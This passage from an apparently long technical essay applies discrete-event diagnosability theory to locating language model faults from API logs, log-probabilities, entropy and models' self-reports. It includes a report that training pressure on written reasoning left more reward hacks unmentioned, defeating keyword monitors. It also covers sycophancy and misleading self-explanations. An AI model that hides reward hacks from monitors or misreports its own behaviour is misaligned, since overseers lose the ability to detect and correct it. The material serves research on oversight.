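| f1, history dropped | query, bad answer | query, cache miss | query, cache miss, bad answer |
| f2, effort lowered | query, bad answer | query | query, bad answer |

The user can't tell f1 from f2, and the operator can't tell either from a healthy session, but someone reading the joined log can tell all three apart.

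Joining requires a way to match entries. If the operator knows only that 3% of the afternoon's requests missed the cache, the user's bad answer could still have either cause. A user can solve this by attaching a request identifier to the complaint, which lets the operator look up the right telemetry. The sample response in OpenAI's *Cancel a response* includes such an identifier, along with a creation time. Yin describes the general arrangement, in which local observers send their findings to a coordinator, who combines them according to an agreed protocol.

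Ruling out faults becomes harder when observers work separately. Bollig shows that even if they promptly detect every fault, they may no longer be able to promptly certify that a healthy run is healthy. For example, if a fault always sends a signal to one of two observers, that observer will detect it. But while the system is healthy, neither observer can certify this, because the other may have just received the signal.

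### Opacity

In the original toy example with unlogged cache misses, no log can prove that f1 occurred. Security researchers call this property opacity and want it for secrets. Bollig defines a system as opaque if an observer can never know that the secret event has occurred. Yin describes stricter versions, which also require the observer to remain unsure about past states after seeing later events, and looser versions, which do not.

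Opacity is a stronger condition than non-diagnosability. If the assistant showed an error message after some lost conversations but not others, the fault would be neither diagnosable nor opaque. Opacity is also harder to check than diagnosability. Every secret run needs a look-alike, so the check has to track sets of possible states, while the verifier for diagnosability tracks only pairs. Bollig proves that checking opacity is PSPACE-complete.

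Some gaps in commercial logs are deliberate. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide to its models' reasoning, says the company returns summaries instead of the original reasoning to prevent misuse. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes restrictions on editing the context around reasoning blocks, which are meant to hinder distillation, the training of another model on Claude's output. These measures are meant to prevent copying, but a customer investigating a bad answer gets the same reduced log.

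### What commercial interfaces return

Developers who call a model through a programming interface (API) can receive other fields along with the answer. The table lists the fields that OpenAI and Anthropic document as of late 2026, each with a pair of faults or other causes that it can help tell apart. Some fields are available from only one of the companies.

| Field | Causes it can separate | What it leaves open |
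|---|---|---|
| Answer text | Corrupted token selection and lowered effort, if foreign characters appear | Most causes of a plain loss of quality |
| Completion status | An answer cut off by the system and one the model ended too soon | Why the model stopped |
| Token log-probabilities | Unlucky sampling and a forward pass that favoured the wrong token | Whether the context, code or weights misled the forward pass |
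| Reasoning blocks | Reasoning that never ran and reasoning that went wrong | Why no reasoning ran |
| Output token count | Lowered effort and a numerical error that leaves length unchanged | Other reasons for short reasoning |
| Cache data | A changed system prompt and unlucky sampling | Which part of the request changed, or whether the cache expired |
| Compaction and settings entries | Shortened history and lowered effort | Whether the shortening lost the decisive detail |
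| Model identifier | A switch to another named model and a changed system prompt | New weights under the old name |
| Tool calls and results | A failed search and a misread search result | Why the model misread the result |

The reasoning field has the most complicated rules. Anthropic never returns the model's raw reasoning. A developer can request a summary, which a different model writes. By default, recent models such as Claude Fable 5.2 return an empty text field with an encrypted copy of the full reasoning attached. In *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic* (McCanna), a user of the company's coding assistant describes opening his session logs and finding a 600-character signature but no reasoning. Even if a log did contain reasoning text, that text might not be truthful.

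A thinking block is evidence that the model reasoned, even if the block is empty. If an application switches thinking on or off between a tool call and its result, Anthropic's interface disables thinking for that request without reporting an error. Anthropic tells developers to check for thinking blocks to find out whether thinking was active. A missing block doesn't identify the cause, however, because a model that sets its own depth of reasoning can also skip reasoning when a request looks simple.

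Token counts also give a rough measure of how much hidden reasoning the model did. Anthropic bills for all the tokens of the original reasoning, whether or not it returns any reasoning text, so the reasoning count is roughly the billed output tokens minus the tokens in the visible answer. A sudden fall in that count across similar requests would point to lowered effort.

Cache data is less decisive in practice than in the toy example. A prompt cache stores the processed beginning of a prompt so that later requests with the same beginning can reuse it. OpenAI offers cache diagnostics on request, and an unexpected miss suggests that an earlier part of the prompt has changed. But at Anthropic, switching thinking modes also invalidates the cache, so a miss could mean that either the history or a setting changed. In the toy example, cache misses distinguished between these two causes.

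OpenAI's reference lists log entries for both of those changes: a compaction item, which marks where the software condensed a long conversation, and a configuration item, which holds new reasoning settings for later responses. The compaction item's content is encrypted, so the programmer whose assistant forgot about UTC could learn that compaction had occurred, but not whether the condensed conversation still included her decision.

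OpenAI's *Create a model response* describes options to include file search results, web search sources and the output of code the model ran in the response. If the retrieved file contains the right figure and the answer contains a different one, the search did not cause the error. The same page tells developers to send back the labels that mark earlier messages as commentary or final answers, because dropping them can make newer models perform worse. Dropping the labels is a product-layer fault that appears only in a log of the requests, so a developer who saves only responses will miss it.

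These fields go to whoever calls the API. The user of a finished product sees only those that its maker chooses to display.

### Log-probabilities as evidence

A log-probability is the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to a token. OpenAI's interface can return it for each token of the answer, together with the most likely alternatives. Suppose the programmer's assistant wrote "local" where it should have written "UTC". If the log gives −3.5 for "local" and −0.05 for "UTC", their probabilities were about 3% and 95%. The forward pass gave the right token the higher probability, so either random sampling happened to pick the unlikely token or the selection code was faulty. If "local" instead had a probability of 97%, the fault arose before the token was selected, in the context, the weights or the computation.

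The investigator has to look at the probability of the first wrong token. Every later token is conditioned on the mistake, so a high probability there may only show that the model continued consistently. Hidden reasoning makes this harder because an unlucky draw during the reasoning may have determined the answer before the visible text began, and the token "local" would then look like a confident choice. OpenAI's option to return token probabilities covers the text of messages but not the reasoning, which comes back encrypted.

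The availability of log-probabilities has also varied by company. When Thoria, Jafari and colleagues (2026) ran the tests in *How Language Models Fail*, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro returned log-probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens at each position, and Claude models returned none.

### Can a supervisor recognise invention from text alone?

Mason and Anand (2026) argue in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* that the missing data sets a hard limit on checking whether a model knows what it is talking about. In their text-only observation model, a supervisor sees only the final answer. They prove two theorems and cite the 1995 work on diagnosability as related to the first.

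Theorem 1 concerns a model that sees only the query q. Write π(r|q) for the probability that it gives response r, and ⊥ for declining to answer. Mason and Anand call the model honest if it gives the correct response with probability at least 1 − ε when there is one, and declines with probability at least 1 − ε when there isn't. Their example is a question about what Dr. Yamamoto's 2021 study concluded about mitochondrial decay. In world A the study exists, and in world B it does not. The model sees the same query in both worlds, so its probabilities are the same, and honesty in both would require

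π(correct|q) + π(⊥|q) ≥ 2(1 − ε)

For any ε below 0.5, the right-hand side exceeds 1, which is impossible for the probabilities of two different responses.

In Theorem 2, the model has retrieved documents, so it could in principle behave differently in the two worlds. Its training depends on a supervisor with a limited budget for checking. If checking a plausible invented answer would exceed that budget in both worlds, the supervisor sees the same question, the same answer and no check result in each. The reward and the expected change to the weights are therefore also the same. Mason and Anand conclude that training cannot teach the model to give this answer in world A and decline in world B.

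Adding more judges doesn't help if each sees only what the previous one passed on. The inclusion from the start of this section applies here too, because processing a log can make different runs look identical but can't distinguish runs that already look identical. This limit doesn't apply to a judge who goes back to the original evidence or obtains new data.

Theorem 1 is a weaker result for diagnosis than it appears, because it limits what a model can do, not what an observer can infer. The proof does not use the log. Even if the supervisor could read every internal activation, the model would still behave identically in both worlds. Its token probabilities would also be identical, so log-probabilities could not separate the worlds either. A supervisor with only the text, however, might settle the question by looking up Dr. Yamamoto. Diagnosis from text depends on whether a model that recalls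 a fact and one that invents it can produce the same text. They surely can in some cases, and those cases are undiagnosable from text by the ordinary definition, without Theorem 1.

Theorem 2 concerns observation, but its final step claims too much. Equal updates from these two cases don't guarantee equal behaviour, because other examples also affect the model. For example, a model that learns on easily checked questions to decline when retrieval finds nothing might do the same on questions that are hard to check.

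### What entropy adds

Mason and Anand's experiments test a more modest claim, that data from the computation helps a supervisor decide which answers to check. They use entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens:

H_t = −Σ p_i log p_i

The entropy of the next-token distribution is zero if one token has all the probability, and grows as the probabilities become more even. One experiment put 200 questions to four small open models, from the OLMo-3, Llama-3.1, Qwen3 and Mistral families. Half the questions had known answers, and half were unanswerable, for example because they asked about invented people or diseases.

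Entropy reached a pooled AUC of 0.757. AUC is the chance that a signal ranks a random pair, one of each kind, in the right order, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. No single text feature exceeded 0.70. Mason and Anand then let each method choose a share of the answers for checking, and replaced the inventions it caught with a refusal to answer. The resulting accuracies were:

| How the method chose answers to check | 10% checked | 20% checked | 30% checked |
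|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the answer | 79.2% | 82.8% | 87.6% |
| Entropy | 81.7% | 86.7% | 90.2% |
| Entropy, plus a lookup for citations | 81.1% | 87.7% | 91.8% |

Accuracy was 75.8% without checks, and checking a random 30% of answers would raise it to about 83% at best. Choosing which answers to check by length, which anyone can measure from the text, did clearly better than that. Choosing by entropy beat length by 2.5 to 3.9 percentage points and added about 2.4% to the computation. The entropy signal also appeared in five other models of up to 671 billion parameters, with AUCs from 0.65 to 0.88, although only the top five log-probabilities were available for them.

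Entropy is a misleading signal for citations. A model can invent a reference fluently because the format is predictable, whereas recalling a real one involves specific details about which it is less certain. Mason and Anand found that entropy was therefore lower for invented citations, and their method flagged genuine citations more often than false ones, so they added a lookup. Refusals are also a problem because "I don't know" can have the same low entropy as a confident correct answer. The more often a model properly declines to answer, the less useful entropy is for telling its responses apart. Mason and Anand also warn that thresholds set on their evenly split questions will not transfer directly to other uses.

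Entropy would help the programmer detect a fault more than isolate it. It might flag the line with the wrong time zone as doubtful, but either a dropped history or a numerical error could make a model uncertain.

### Signatures within an answer

How uncertainty changes over an answer may be more informative than its average. Thoria and colleagues computed entropy and four related measures over the first 128 to 2,048 tokens of models' written reasoning, and trained a simple classifier on them to predict whether the final answer would be wrong. On some combinations of model and benchmark, the classifier did best with an early portion of the reasoning, and including later tokens made it worse. They call this committed failure, because the model seems to settle on a wrong approach early. On others, the classifier did best with the full reasoning, a pattern they call persistent uncertainty. The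 expected patterns held in 20 of the 23 combinations, which covered mathematics, science and programming.

Sampling a model's answer repeatedly exposes the failure if the model is persistently uncertain, because its answers disagree. A model committed to a wrong answer tends to repeat it, so agreement between samples is misleading.

One log is not enough to make this distinction. Thoria and colleagues assign a pattern to a model's performance on a whole benchmark, using many answers already marked right or wrong. Their method becomes unreliable when failures are very rare or very common, so they excluded a set of law-school admission questions on which every model they ran fell outside the usable range. The method also requires log-probabilities for the reasoning, which neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's interface returns when the reasoning is hidden.

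Log-probabilities can also help distinguish a misread prompt from a mistake in writing the answer. In *From Input Perception to Predictive Insight*, Mi, Villavicencio and Moosavi (2025) used the probability a model assigned to each word of the input to predict errors on idioms, metaphors and similar figures of speech before the model produced any output. On the hardest test sets, simple averages of the input's likelihood detected no errors for several of the larger models, while features that tracked local variation detected some. Mi and colleagues present the method as suitable for models available only through an API, but it needs probabilities for the prompt, and the log-probability option in OpenAI's API reference returns them only for the assistant's messages.

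## The model's own account as evidence

The programmer whose assistant used local time instead of UTC can also ask it why. The reply will probably be fluent and plausible, and it becomes part of her log, along with any written reasoning the product shows her. Unlike a cache miss or a token count, these entries come from the model whose behaviour is in question.

An extra log entry, such as the model's own account, can't make a diagnosis worse for a reader who knows which accounts each fault can produce. But a reader who simply believes the account may discard a possible fault that the account doesn't rule out.

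### When an account separates two faults

Asking a model why it failed is certain to distinguish two faults only if the model could never give the same account with either one. It can give the same account if what it says doesn't depend on the fault, or if one fault distorts the account so that it fits a different cause.

Suppose the programmer asks, "Which time format did we agree on?" She must leave UTC out of the question, since mentioning it would give the model the answer. If the product layer dropped the history, the model may reply that it can find no such decision. If the history is intact, the model can repeat the decision, which points towards another cause, such as lowered effort. A question that would separate lowered effort from a numerical error is much harder to find. If nothing in the context mentions the effort setting, the model has the same text to work from in both cases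 and could give the same apology.

A model's account of itself can be useful even when it is false, if it is always wrong in a known way and can be corrected, like a thermometer that reads ten degrees low. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) points out that a true account can also be useless. For example, a model may correctly describe itself as a transformer because its training data taught it to, without examining its own workings. Lindsey therefore requires a self-report to be grounded, meaning that the description would have changed if the internal state had been different.

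One of Lindsey's experiments on Anthropic's Claude models shows how interference can distort a model's account. Lindsey showed a model a sentence, forced its reply to be an unrelated word such as "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to say that. Normally the model called the word an accident. When Lindsey also planted the internal activity pattern for "bread" before the forced reply, the model tended to accept the word as intended, and made up a reason for it. Someone reading only the transcript would see the model's reason for the word but not that Lindsey had inserted it.

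Asking a model to explain its answer can also change the answer. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper on self-explanations, cites evidence that requesting an explanation can make a model's predictions worse. Asking after the model has answered avoids this problem, but the explanation may differ between runs on identical input, so a single explanation is weak evidence.

### Reports of planted thoughts

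The best evidence that a model's account can depend on its internal state comes from experiments in which researchers know the state because they set it. Lindsey recorded a model's activations in response to a word, subtracted the average for other words, and added the difference to the activations during a later conversation. Lindsey told the model that such injections were possible and asked whether it detected one. A trial counted as a success only if the model said yes, identified the concept, and reported the injection before using the word.

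Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and injection strength. In 100 trials without an injection, the production models never reported one. That result is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%, but even at that rate a successful report would be roughly seven times as likely with an injection as without. A "no" is much weaker evidence, because the model also failed in about 80% of the trials with an injection.

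Here too, a model can detect a fault without isolating it. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) repeated the experiment with Qwen and Llama models and 821 concepts. The models often detected the injection but named the wrong concept. They raised no false alarms in 30 and 50 control runs. Success also depends heavily on the concept. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) tested 500 concepts and found that the model detected 242 of them at least 32% of the time and the rest less often.

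These experiments give the model a large hint by describing the kind of interference to look for. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 injection trials suggested awareness of the concept. An investigator who doesn't yet know what has gone wrong would have to ask a similarly general question. No experiment of this kind tested a dropped history or a faulty numerical routine, so the 20% figure can't be assumed to apply to serving and product-layer faults.

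### Explanations of single answers

A user more often wants to know the reason for a particular answer. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model's explanations of its answers help an observer predict what the model will do next. In one task, a model reads a short description of a patient, judges whether the patient has heart disease, and explains its judgement. A second model then predicts the first model's answer for a similar patient, once without the explanation and once with it. If the explanation correctly describes what the answer depended on, it should improve the prediction.

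Mayne and colleagues measure the improvement as a share of the greatest improvement possible:

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

NSG stands for normalized simulatability gain. If the predictor is right 70% of the time without the explanation and 76% with it, the gain is 0.06/0.30, or 20%. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions, NSG ranged from 11% to 37%. The result also held when the predictor was given the models' written reasoning instead of their explanations to users. Explanations by other models that had given the same answer helped the predictor less, even when those models were stronger, which suggests that a model's explanation contains information an outsider lacks.

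Between 5% and 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictor models made the wrong prediction after reading them. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to have a car continue straight and kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the sexes were reversed, it chose to swerve and kill the four men. Most readers would have accepted the explanation if they had seen only the first answer.

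### Reports of trained habits

Some faults show only over many answers, but models can sometimes report a habit deliberately trained into them. Lindsey recounts an experiment in which researchers trained GPT-4o to make choices using a randomly generated weight for each attribute. The model then reported the weights accurately without seeing its own choices.

Researchers have also trained models to make such reports. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) starts with many copies of a model, each trained to have a different known behaviour. It then trains one adapter, a small set of additional weights, to make each copy describe its own behaviour, and tests it on copies left out of the training. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, compared this method with their own adapter on seven planted behaviours. Their adapter detected all seven,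 while the earlier one missed some entirely. In those cases it consistently reported the wrong behaviour, so an account that is the same every time can still be wrong. Both methods need the model's weights, which users of commercial services don't have.

Habits that nobody planted are harder for a model to report accurately. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) measured how often models behaved in certain ways and asked the models to predict those rates. Its nine tests covered behaviors such as discrimination, lying under pressure and breaking rules while using tools. The study tested six small and mid-sized models, plus three frontier models with and without reasoning, for a total of twelve configurations.

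The test of sycophancy shows the method. A model answers multiple-choice questions in many school and university subjects, and the user then insists that a different option is correct. The measured rate is how often the model gives up a right answer in each subject. A good self-prediction identifies the subjects in which the model gives in most, so Blandfort and Pawar score it by its correlation with the measured rates. They also ask the same question about "capable AI agents in general", to find out whether a correct answer has anything to do with the particular model. The averages over all models and tests were:

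| Basis of the prediction | Correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model's prediction from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| Its prediction for AI agents in general, same description | 0.16 |
| Its prediction from its own record on other items | 0.19 |
| An outside model's prediction from the same record | 0.28 |
| Its prediction after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
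| Its prediction for AI agents in general, same questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' predictions about themselves, same questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

Giving a model more information improved its predictions, but even with the exact questions, they fitted its own behaviour about as well (0.27) as other models' behaviour (0.25). Similarity between the models can't fully explain this, because most of the reliably measured variation on the tests of rule-breaking with tools was specific to each model. The study detected no advantage for frontier models over small ones.

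One of the six candidate causes in the programmer's case is that the company put new weights under the old product name. If two different models describe themselves in nearly the same way, a self-description is unlikely to reveal the change.

The wording of the question did change the level of the predictions. On tests where a high rate is harmful, models working from a description predicted rates 15 percentage points lower when asked about themselves than when asked about AI agents in general. A model's statement that it wouldn't do something is therefore weak evidence for ruling that behaviour out.

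Blandfort and Pawar offer a hypothesis for why some self-reports are accurate and these general ones are not. What a model will say next is represented in the activations of the current forward pass, so training can teach the model to report it. How often it does something across many situations would not be represented in any single pass. When they trained Llama-3.3-70B to predict properties of its own response to a single prompt, its accuracy rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, but the correlation between its general self-reports and its behaviour barely changed, from 0.18 to 0.19. They propose further experiments to test the hypothesis.

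### Different failures behind one transcript

When a model wrongly predicts its own behavior, the investigator also has to diagnose the prediction, which can fail at several points. Blandfort and Pawar divide the process of self-prediction into eight links.

| Link | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| L0, shared assumptions | Asking alters the behaviour, or a different configuration answers |
| L1, from intention to question | The question leaves out what the test measures |
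| L2, from question to interpretation | The model takes the question in another sense |
| L3, from interpretation to self-knowledge | The model lacks the information or combines it badly |
| L4, from self-knowledge to answer | The model refuses, misreports or has a trained bias |
| L5, from answer to prediction | The researcher draws the wrong conclusion |
| L6, from disposition to behaviour | The test situation or chance changes what the model does |
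| L7, from behaviour to score | The measurement is noisy or wrong |

*Diagnosing Language Model Failures from Input-Output Logs* argues that its list of links is complete because the list includes every step between the model's disposition and the two numbers being compared. It does not claim to list every mechanism within each link.

Controls can rule out faults in some of the links. The models' answers were highly stable on repetition, so noisy reporting wasn't the cause. Showing a model the exact test items rules out a vague question, a misunderstanding and a mismatch between question and test, at least for tests with short exchanges. That leaves L3 and L4, where the transcript may not be enough to identify the fault. A model may confabulate, making up an account on the spot. It may sincerely repeat a second-hand picture of AI assistants absorbed from its training text. Or it may have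 accurate information and consistently misreport it. Blandfort and Pawar point out that all three can produce the same transcript.

In diagnosability terms, the three are observationally equivalent. Blandfort and Pawar therefore assign each failure to the coarsest category that the evidence supports, much as an engineer would merge fault classes. They also tried a survey technique for sensitive questions, in which the model gives only the number of items on a list that apply to it, without identifying any of them. The technique recovered no signal, which counts against simple reticence as the general explanation, but they acknowledge that they can't fully separate ignorance from strategic misreporting.

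### Self-reported confidence

Mason and Anand asked the four small open models from their entropy experiments, "How confident are you in this answer?" The models reported moderate confidence in correct answers and the highest confidence in plausible inventions, such as an account of a conference talk that never took place. As a signal of correctness, the reports had an AUC of 0.28 to 0.36, which means that when one answer was correct and the other invented, the models were more confident in the invention about two-thirds of the time.

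This result is a partial exception to Mason and Anand's conclusion about supervisors who see only text. Reversing a signal with an AUC of 0.28 gives an AUC of 0.72, so these reports did contain information about correctness. But an investigator would have to know when to reverse them. The same models expressed more doubt about questions that nobody could answer, such as what was in the next room, and a rule of trusting doubtful answers would fail there. Blandfort and Pawar found that some models' assessments of their own sycophancy were also inverted, and that the direction depended on the model. An investigator would first have to calibrate the reports on answers from the same model already known to be right or wrong.

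The inversion does not seem inevitable either. Lindsey cites earlier work in which researchers trained GPT-3 to express its uncertainty in words, and its estimates stayed moderately accurate on new kinds of questions.

### Training pressure on written reasoning

Training can also remove information from a model's account. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, examines a run in which training acted directly on the model's written reasoning. The run was small and wasn't part of any production model. Google looked at how often the model used reward hacks, which are ways to score well without doing the task as intended.

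During training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who monitored the run by counting hacking terms would have seen a large apparent improvement. In a comparable run after Google had hidden the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the decline.

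In the language of projections, this pressure turned an observable event into an unobservable one in a growing share of runs. A run with a shortcut used to leave "prompt, reasoning that mentions a shortcut, answer" in the log most of the time. After training, it more often left "prompt, ordinary reasoning, answer", which is also the log of an honest run. Shortcuts were not strictly diagnosable from the reasoning even at the start, because 11.2% of them already left no mention. But silence was better evidence of honesty then. Suppose that one solution in five uses a shortcut and that honest solutions never mention one. The probability that a solution with silent reasoning uses a shortcut is then

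(0.2 × 0.112) / (0.2 × 0.112 + 0.8) ≈ 2.7%

at the start of training. With 0.364 in place of 0.112, it is about 8.3%.

A user could not detect this from a single log, because the reasoning still looks normal. They would need to know how the developer trained the model or have an independent way to check the solutions. Google could count the silent hacks only because it had such a check.

Changes to a model's design could have a similar effect without any such pressure. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a report that OpenAI's Astra model would use "recurrent depth", a technique that lets it work outside the usual sequence of reasoning steps. An investigator with access to the complete reasoning text still cannot read any reasoning that the model does without writing it down.

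## Random outputs: from certainty to sample sizes

In the toy assistant, a healthy run never contained a bad answer, so a single bad answer proved that a fault had occurred. A real model picks its tokens at random, so even a healthy one sometimes writes "local" where it should write "UTC". If nothing restricts the random choice, no text can prove that a fault occurred.

### Why every answer is possible

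The forward pass gives each token i in the vocabulary a score ℓ_i. The usual selection rule turns these scores into probabilities with a formula called the softmax:

p_i = exp(ℓ_i / T) / Σ_j exp(ℓ_j / T)

T is the temperature, a positive number. Raising it spreads the probability more evenly across tokens. The exponential of a finite number is positive, so every token, including the marker that ends the answer, has a positive probability at every step. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it is also positive.

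A dropped history, a lower effort setting or new weights would change the scores but leave them finite. A healthy assistant could therefore have written any text that a faulty one writes in reply to the same prompts. If the log w holds only text, E(w) always contains a fault-free run. In the verifier, the faulty and healthy copies can give the same answers forever, so the test returns "no" for every such fault. By the same argument, no text can prove that the assistant is healthy.

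If a healthy model gives each of 200 tokens a probability of one in a thousand, the whole answer has a probability of 10⁻⁶⁰⁰. In practice we would treat that answer as impossible, but the classical condition treats a probability of 10⁻⁶⁰⁰ the same as one half. Log entries that don't come from the softmax, such as error codes, can still be decisive.

### Settings that rule some answers out

Many services restrict the random choice of tokens. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Either method gives all other tokens a probability of exactly zero, so there are some texts that a healthy model cannot produce.

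Suppose a healthy assistant with the full conversation gives "UTC" a probability of 95% and "local" 3%. With p = 0.9, top-p sampling keeps only "UTC". If the assistant then writes "local", unlucky sampling at that step can't explain it. Something must have changed the scores or the selection, though we can't tell what from the word alone.

To use this argument, an investigator needs a trusted copy of the model to determine which tokens the healthy model would have kept. If the model also has hidden reasoning, the investigator would have to rule out every permitted line of reasoning that makes "local" the most likely word.

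Deterministic decoding always takes the token with the highest score. If the server's arithmetic does not depend on the batch, a healthy model has one answer to each prompt, and any other answer proves that something changed. Otherwise, batch size can alter the rounding and change which token scores highest when the scores are close, so a healthy server may have several possible answers. An operator can also keep random sampling and log the random bits. Replaying the request with the same bits on a trusted copy should reproduce the answer exactly.

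Deterministic decoding can also hide a fault. If a fault lowers the probability of "UTC" from 95% to 60%, the model still writes "UTC" every time. Under unrestricted sampling, the same fault would cause many more errors. No single error would be conclusive, but the increase would be hard to miss.

### Almost certain diagnosis

Thorsley and Teneketzis (2005), in *Diagnosability of stochastic discrete-event systems*, adapted the classical definition to systems whose events have known probabilities. They defined two weaker conditions, A-diagnosability and AA-diagnosability. Thorsley, Yoo and Garcia, in *Diagnosability of Stochastic Discrete-Event Systems Under Unreliable Observations*, restate both. With a single fault class and the notation used earlier, A-diagnosability is

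(∀ε > 0)(∃N)(∀s ∈ Ψ(Σ_f))(∀n ≥ N) Pr[ D is false for st | t ∈ L/s, |t| = n ] < ε

D still means that every run with the same log contains the fault, so the observer must be certain before declaring a fault. But the observer no longer has to reach certainty on every run, as long as the probability of still being unsure n events after the fault falls towards zero as n grows.

Suppose a model uses truncated sampling, and after a fault each answer has a 2% chance of containing a token that the healthy model would always have excluded. The fault could go unnoticed for any number of answers, so it isn't diagnosable in the classical sense. But the probability of seeing no such token in n answers is 0.98ⁿ, which falls below 1% at 228 answers.

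Under unrestricted sampling, D is never true for a log of text, and A-diagnosability fails as well. AA-diagnosability therefore also relaxes the demand for certainty. It replaces D with

D_α: Pr( the run contains a fault | the log ) > α

and requires the same limit for every α below 1. The observer may now make false accusations, but can make them as rare as desired by waiting longer.

Duflot, Lefaucheux and Plaid, in *Diagnosis of Stochastic Systems*, give a small example that separates the two conditions. A healthy system emits the symbol a with probability 3/4 and b with probability 1/4, and a faulty one has these probabilities the other way round. Every sequence is possible either way, so the observer is never certain, but in the long run a faulty system will almost surely emit more b's than a's. Haddad (2026), in *Semantical and Algorithmic Features of Diagnosis and Prediction*, works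 out the risk of error for an observer who declares a fault after n_a a's and n_b b's, when half of all runs are faulty:

1 / (1 + 3^(n_b − n_a))

With three more b's than a's, the risk is 1/28, or 3.6%. With ten more, it is below 0.002%.

### Checking the weaker conditions

One would expect a weaker condition to be easier to check, but the costs don't follow that order.

| Condition | When the observer may declare a fault | Cost of checking |
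|---|---|---|
| Diagnosability | When certain, within a fixed delay on every run | Polynomial time |
| A-diagnosability | When certain, with probability approaching 1 | PSPACE-complete |
| AA-diagnosability | When the probability of a fault exceeds α, for every α below 1 | Polynomial time |
| The same with one fixed error rate | When the probability of a fault exceeds 1 − ε, for one given ε | Undecidable |

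*Foundation of Diagnosis and Predictability in Probabilistic Systems* showed that an earlier polynomial-time procedure for the exact conditions was wrong. Bertrand, Haddad and Lefaucheux (2016) summarise the corrected results for the A and AA conditions in *Diagnosis in Infinite-State Probabilistic Systems*. In *Diagnosability Verification for Automata and Petri Nets*, Miao, Jančar and colleagues have since given a faster test for the non-probabilistic form of A-diagnosability, which requires every fault to have some continuation that reveals it. Ignoring smaller factors, the new test takes about 2ⁿ steps for n states, compared with 2⁴ⁿ for the previous one, so six states take about 64 steps instead of nearly 17 million.

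AA-diagnosability is easier to check because it depends on a simpler property of the output distributions. The total variation distance between two systems is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. When this distance is 1, an observer who watches long enough can almost always tell the two systems apart. *On the Total Variation Distance of Labelled Markov Chains* (Chen and Kiefer, 2014) gives a polynomial-time test for whether the distance is 1. Computing the distance when it is below 1 is much harder. *On Computing the Total Variation Distance of Hidden Markov Models* (Kiefer, 2018) proves that even approximating it is at least as hard as a large family of difficult counting problems.

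Lefaucheux's *Approximate Diagnosis and Opacity of Stochastic Systems* uses the distance test to decide AA-diagnosability. A system is not AA-diagnosable exactly when a faulty state and a fault-free state can follow the same log, the distance between their future outputs is below 1, and the system can never develop a fault from the fault-free state. If a fault is bound to happen eventually, no such fault-free state exists, so the system is AA-diagnosable even if its outputs carry no information. The observer becomes confident that a fault has occurred simply because enough time has passed, whereas an investigator would rather know whether the fault is affecting answers now.

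*Verification of AA-Diagnosability in Probabilistic Finite Automata is PSPACE-Hard* (2019) appears to contradict the polynomial-time result, but the two may use different definitions. Thorsley and colleagues require one delay N that works for every occurrence of the fault, while Haddad lets the delay depend on the run. According to *Accurate approximate diagnosability of stochastic systems*, the version with a uniform delay is undecidable.

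### How much one failure proves

These tests show whether confidence will eventually grow, but an investigator with a finite log also needs to know how fast. The likelihood ratio measures this. It is the probability of the observed result if the fault is present, divided by its probability if the assistant is healthy. Multiplying the odds of a fault before the observation by this ratio gives the odds afterwards.

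Suppose that 5% of answers are failures in normal service and 8% are failures under the fault:

| Result of one request | Healthy | Faulty | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 5% | 8% | 1.6 |
| Good answer | 95% | 92% | 0.968 |

One bad answer multiplies the odds of a fault by only 1.6. If the programmer thought a fault was 50% likely before the bad answer, she should now think it is about 62% likely. About fifteen good answers would cancel this increase.

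If the requests are independent, their ratios multiply, so the logarithms add. The average gain per request when the fault is present is called the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D_KL = 0.08 ln(0.08/0.05) + 0.92 ln(0.92/0.95) ≈ 0.0081 nats

Evidence is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. Odds of 100 to 1 correspond to ln 100 ≈ 4.61 nats, so the expected evidence reaches that level after about 4.61/0.00808 ≈ 570 affected requests. In Duflot and colleagues' example, where each symbol has a ratio of 3 or 1/3, about nine symbols are enough.

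In 570 requests, an investigator can expect about 46 failures from a faulty assistant and 28 or 29 from a healthy one, but the actual counts vary by chance. Because the figure of 570 is based on an average, roughly half of all samples of that size from a faulty assistant give less than 100 to 1. The total evidence has a standard deviation of about 3.3 nats, so about 8% of these samples favour the conclusion that the assistant is healthy. For a 95% chance of reaching 100 to 1, the investigator needs about 1,700 requests.

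The calculation also treats the normal failure rate as known. If the 5% was estimated from only 570 earlier requests, its standard error would be about 0.9 percentage points, almost a third of the difference the investigator hopes to detect.

The person or program that grades answers as failures or successes can also make mistakes. Thorsley and colleagues extend both stochastic conditions to sensors that sometimes miss an event or report the wrong one, and a grader is such a sensor. If the grader misses 20% of failures and wrongly rejects 5% of good answers, the recorded failure rates become 8.75% and 11%, the divergence falls to about 0.0030 nats, and the expected number of requests rises from 570 to about 1,560.

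### A fault in a small share of traffic

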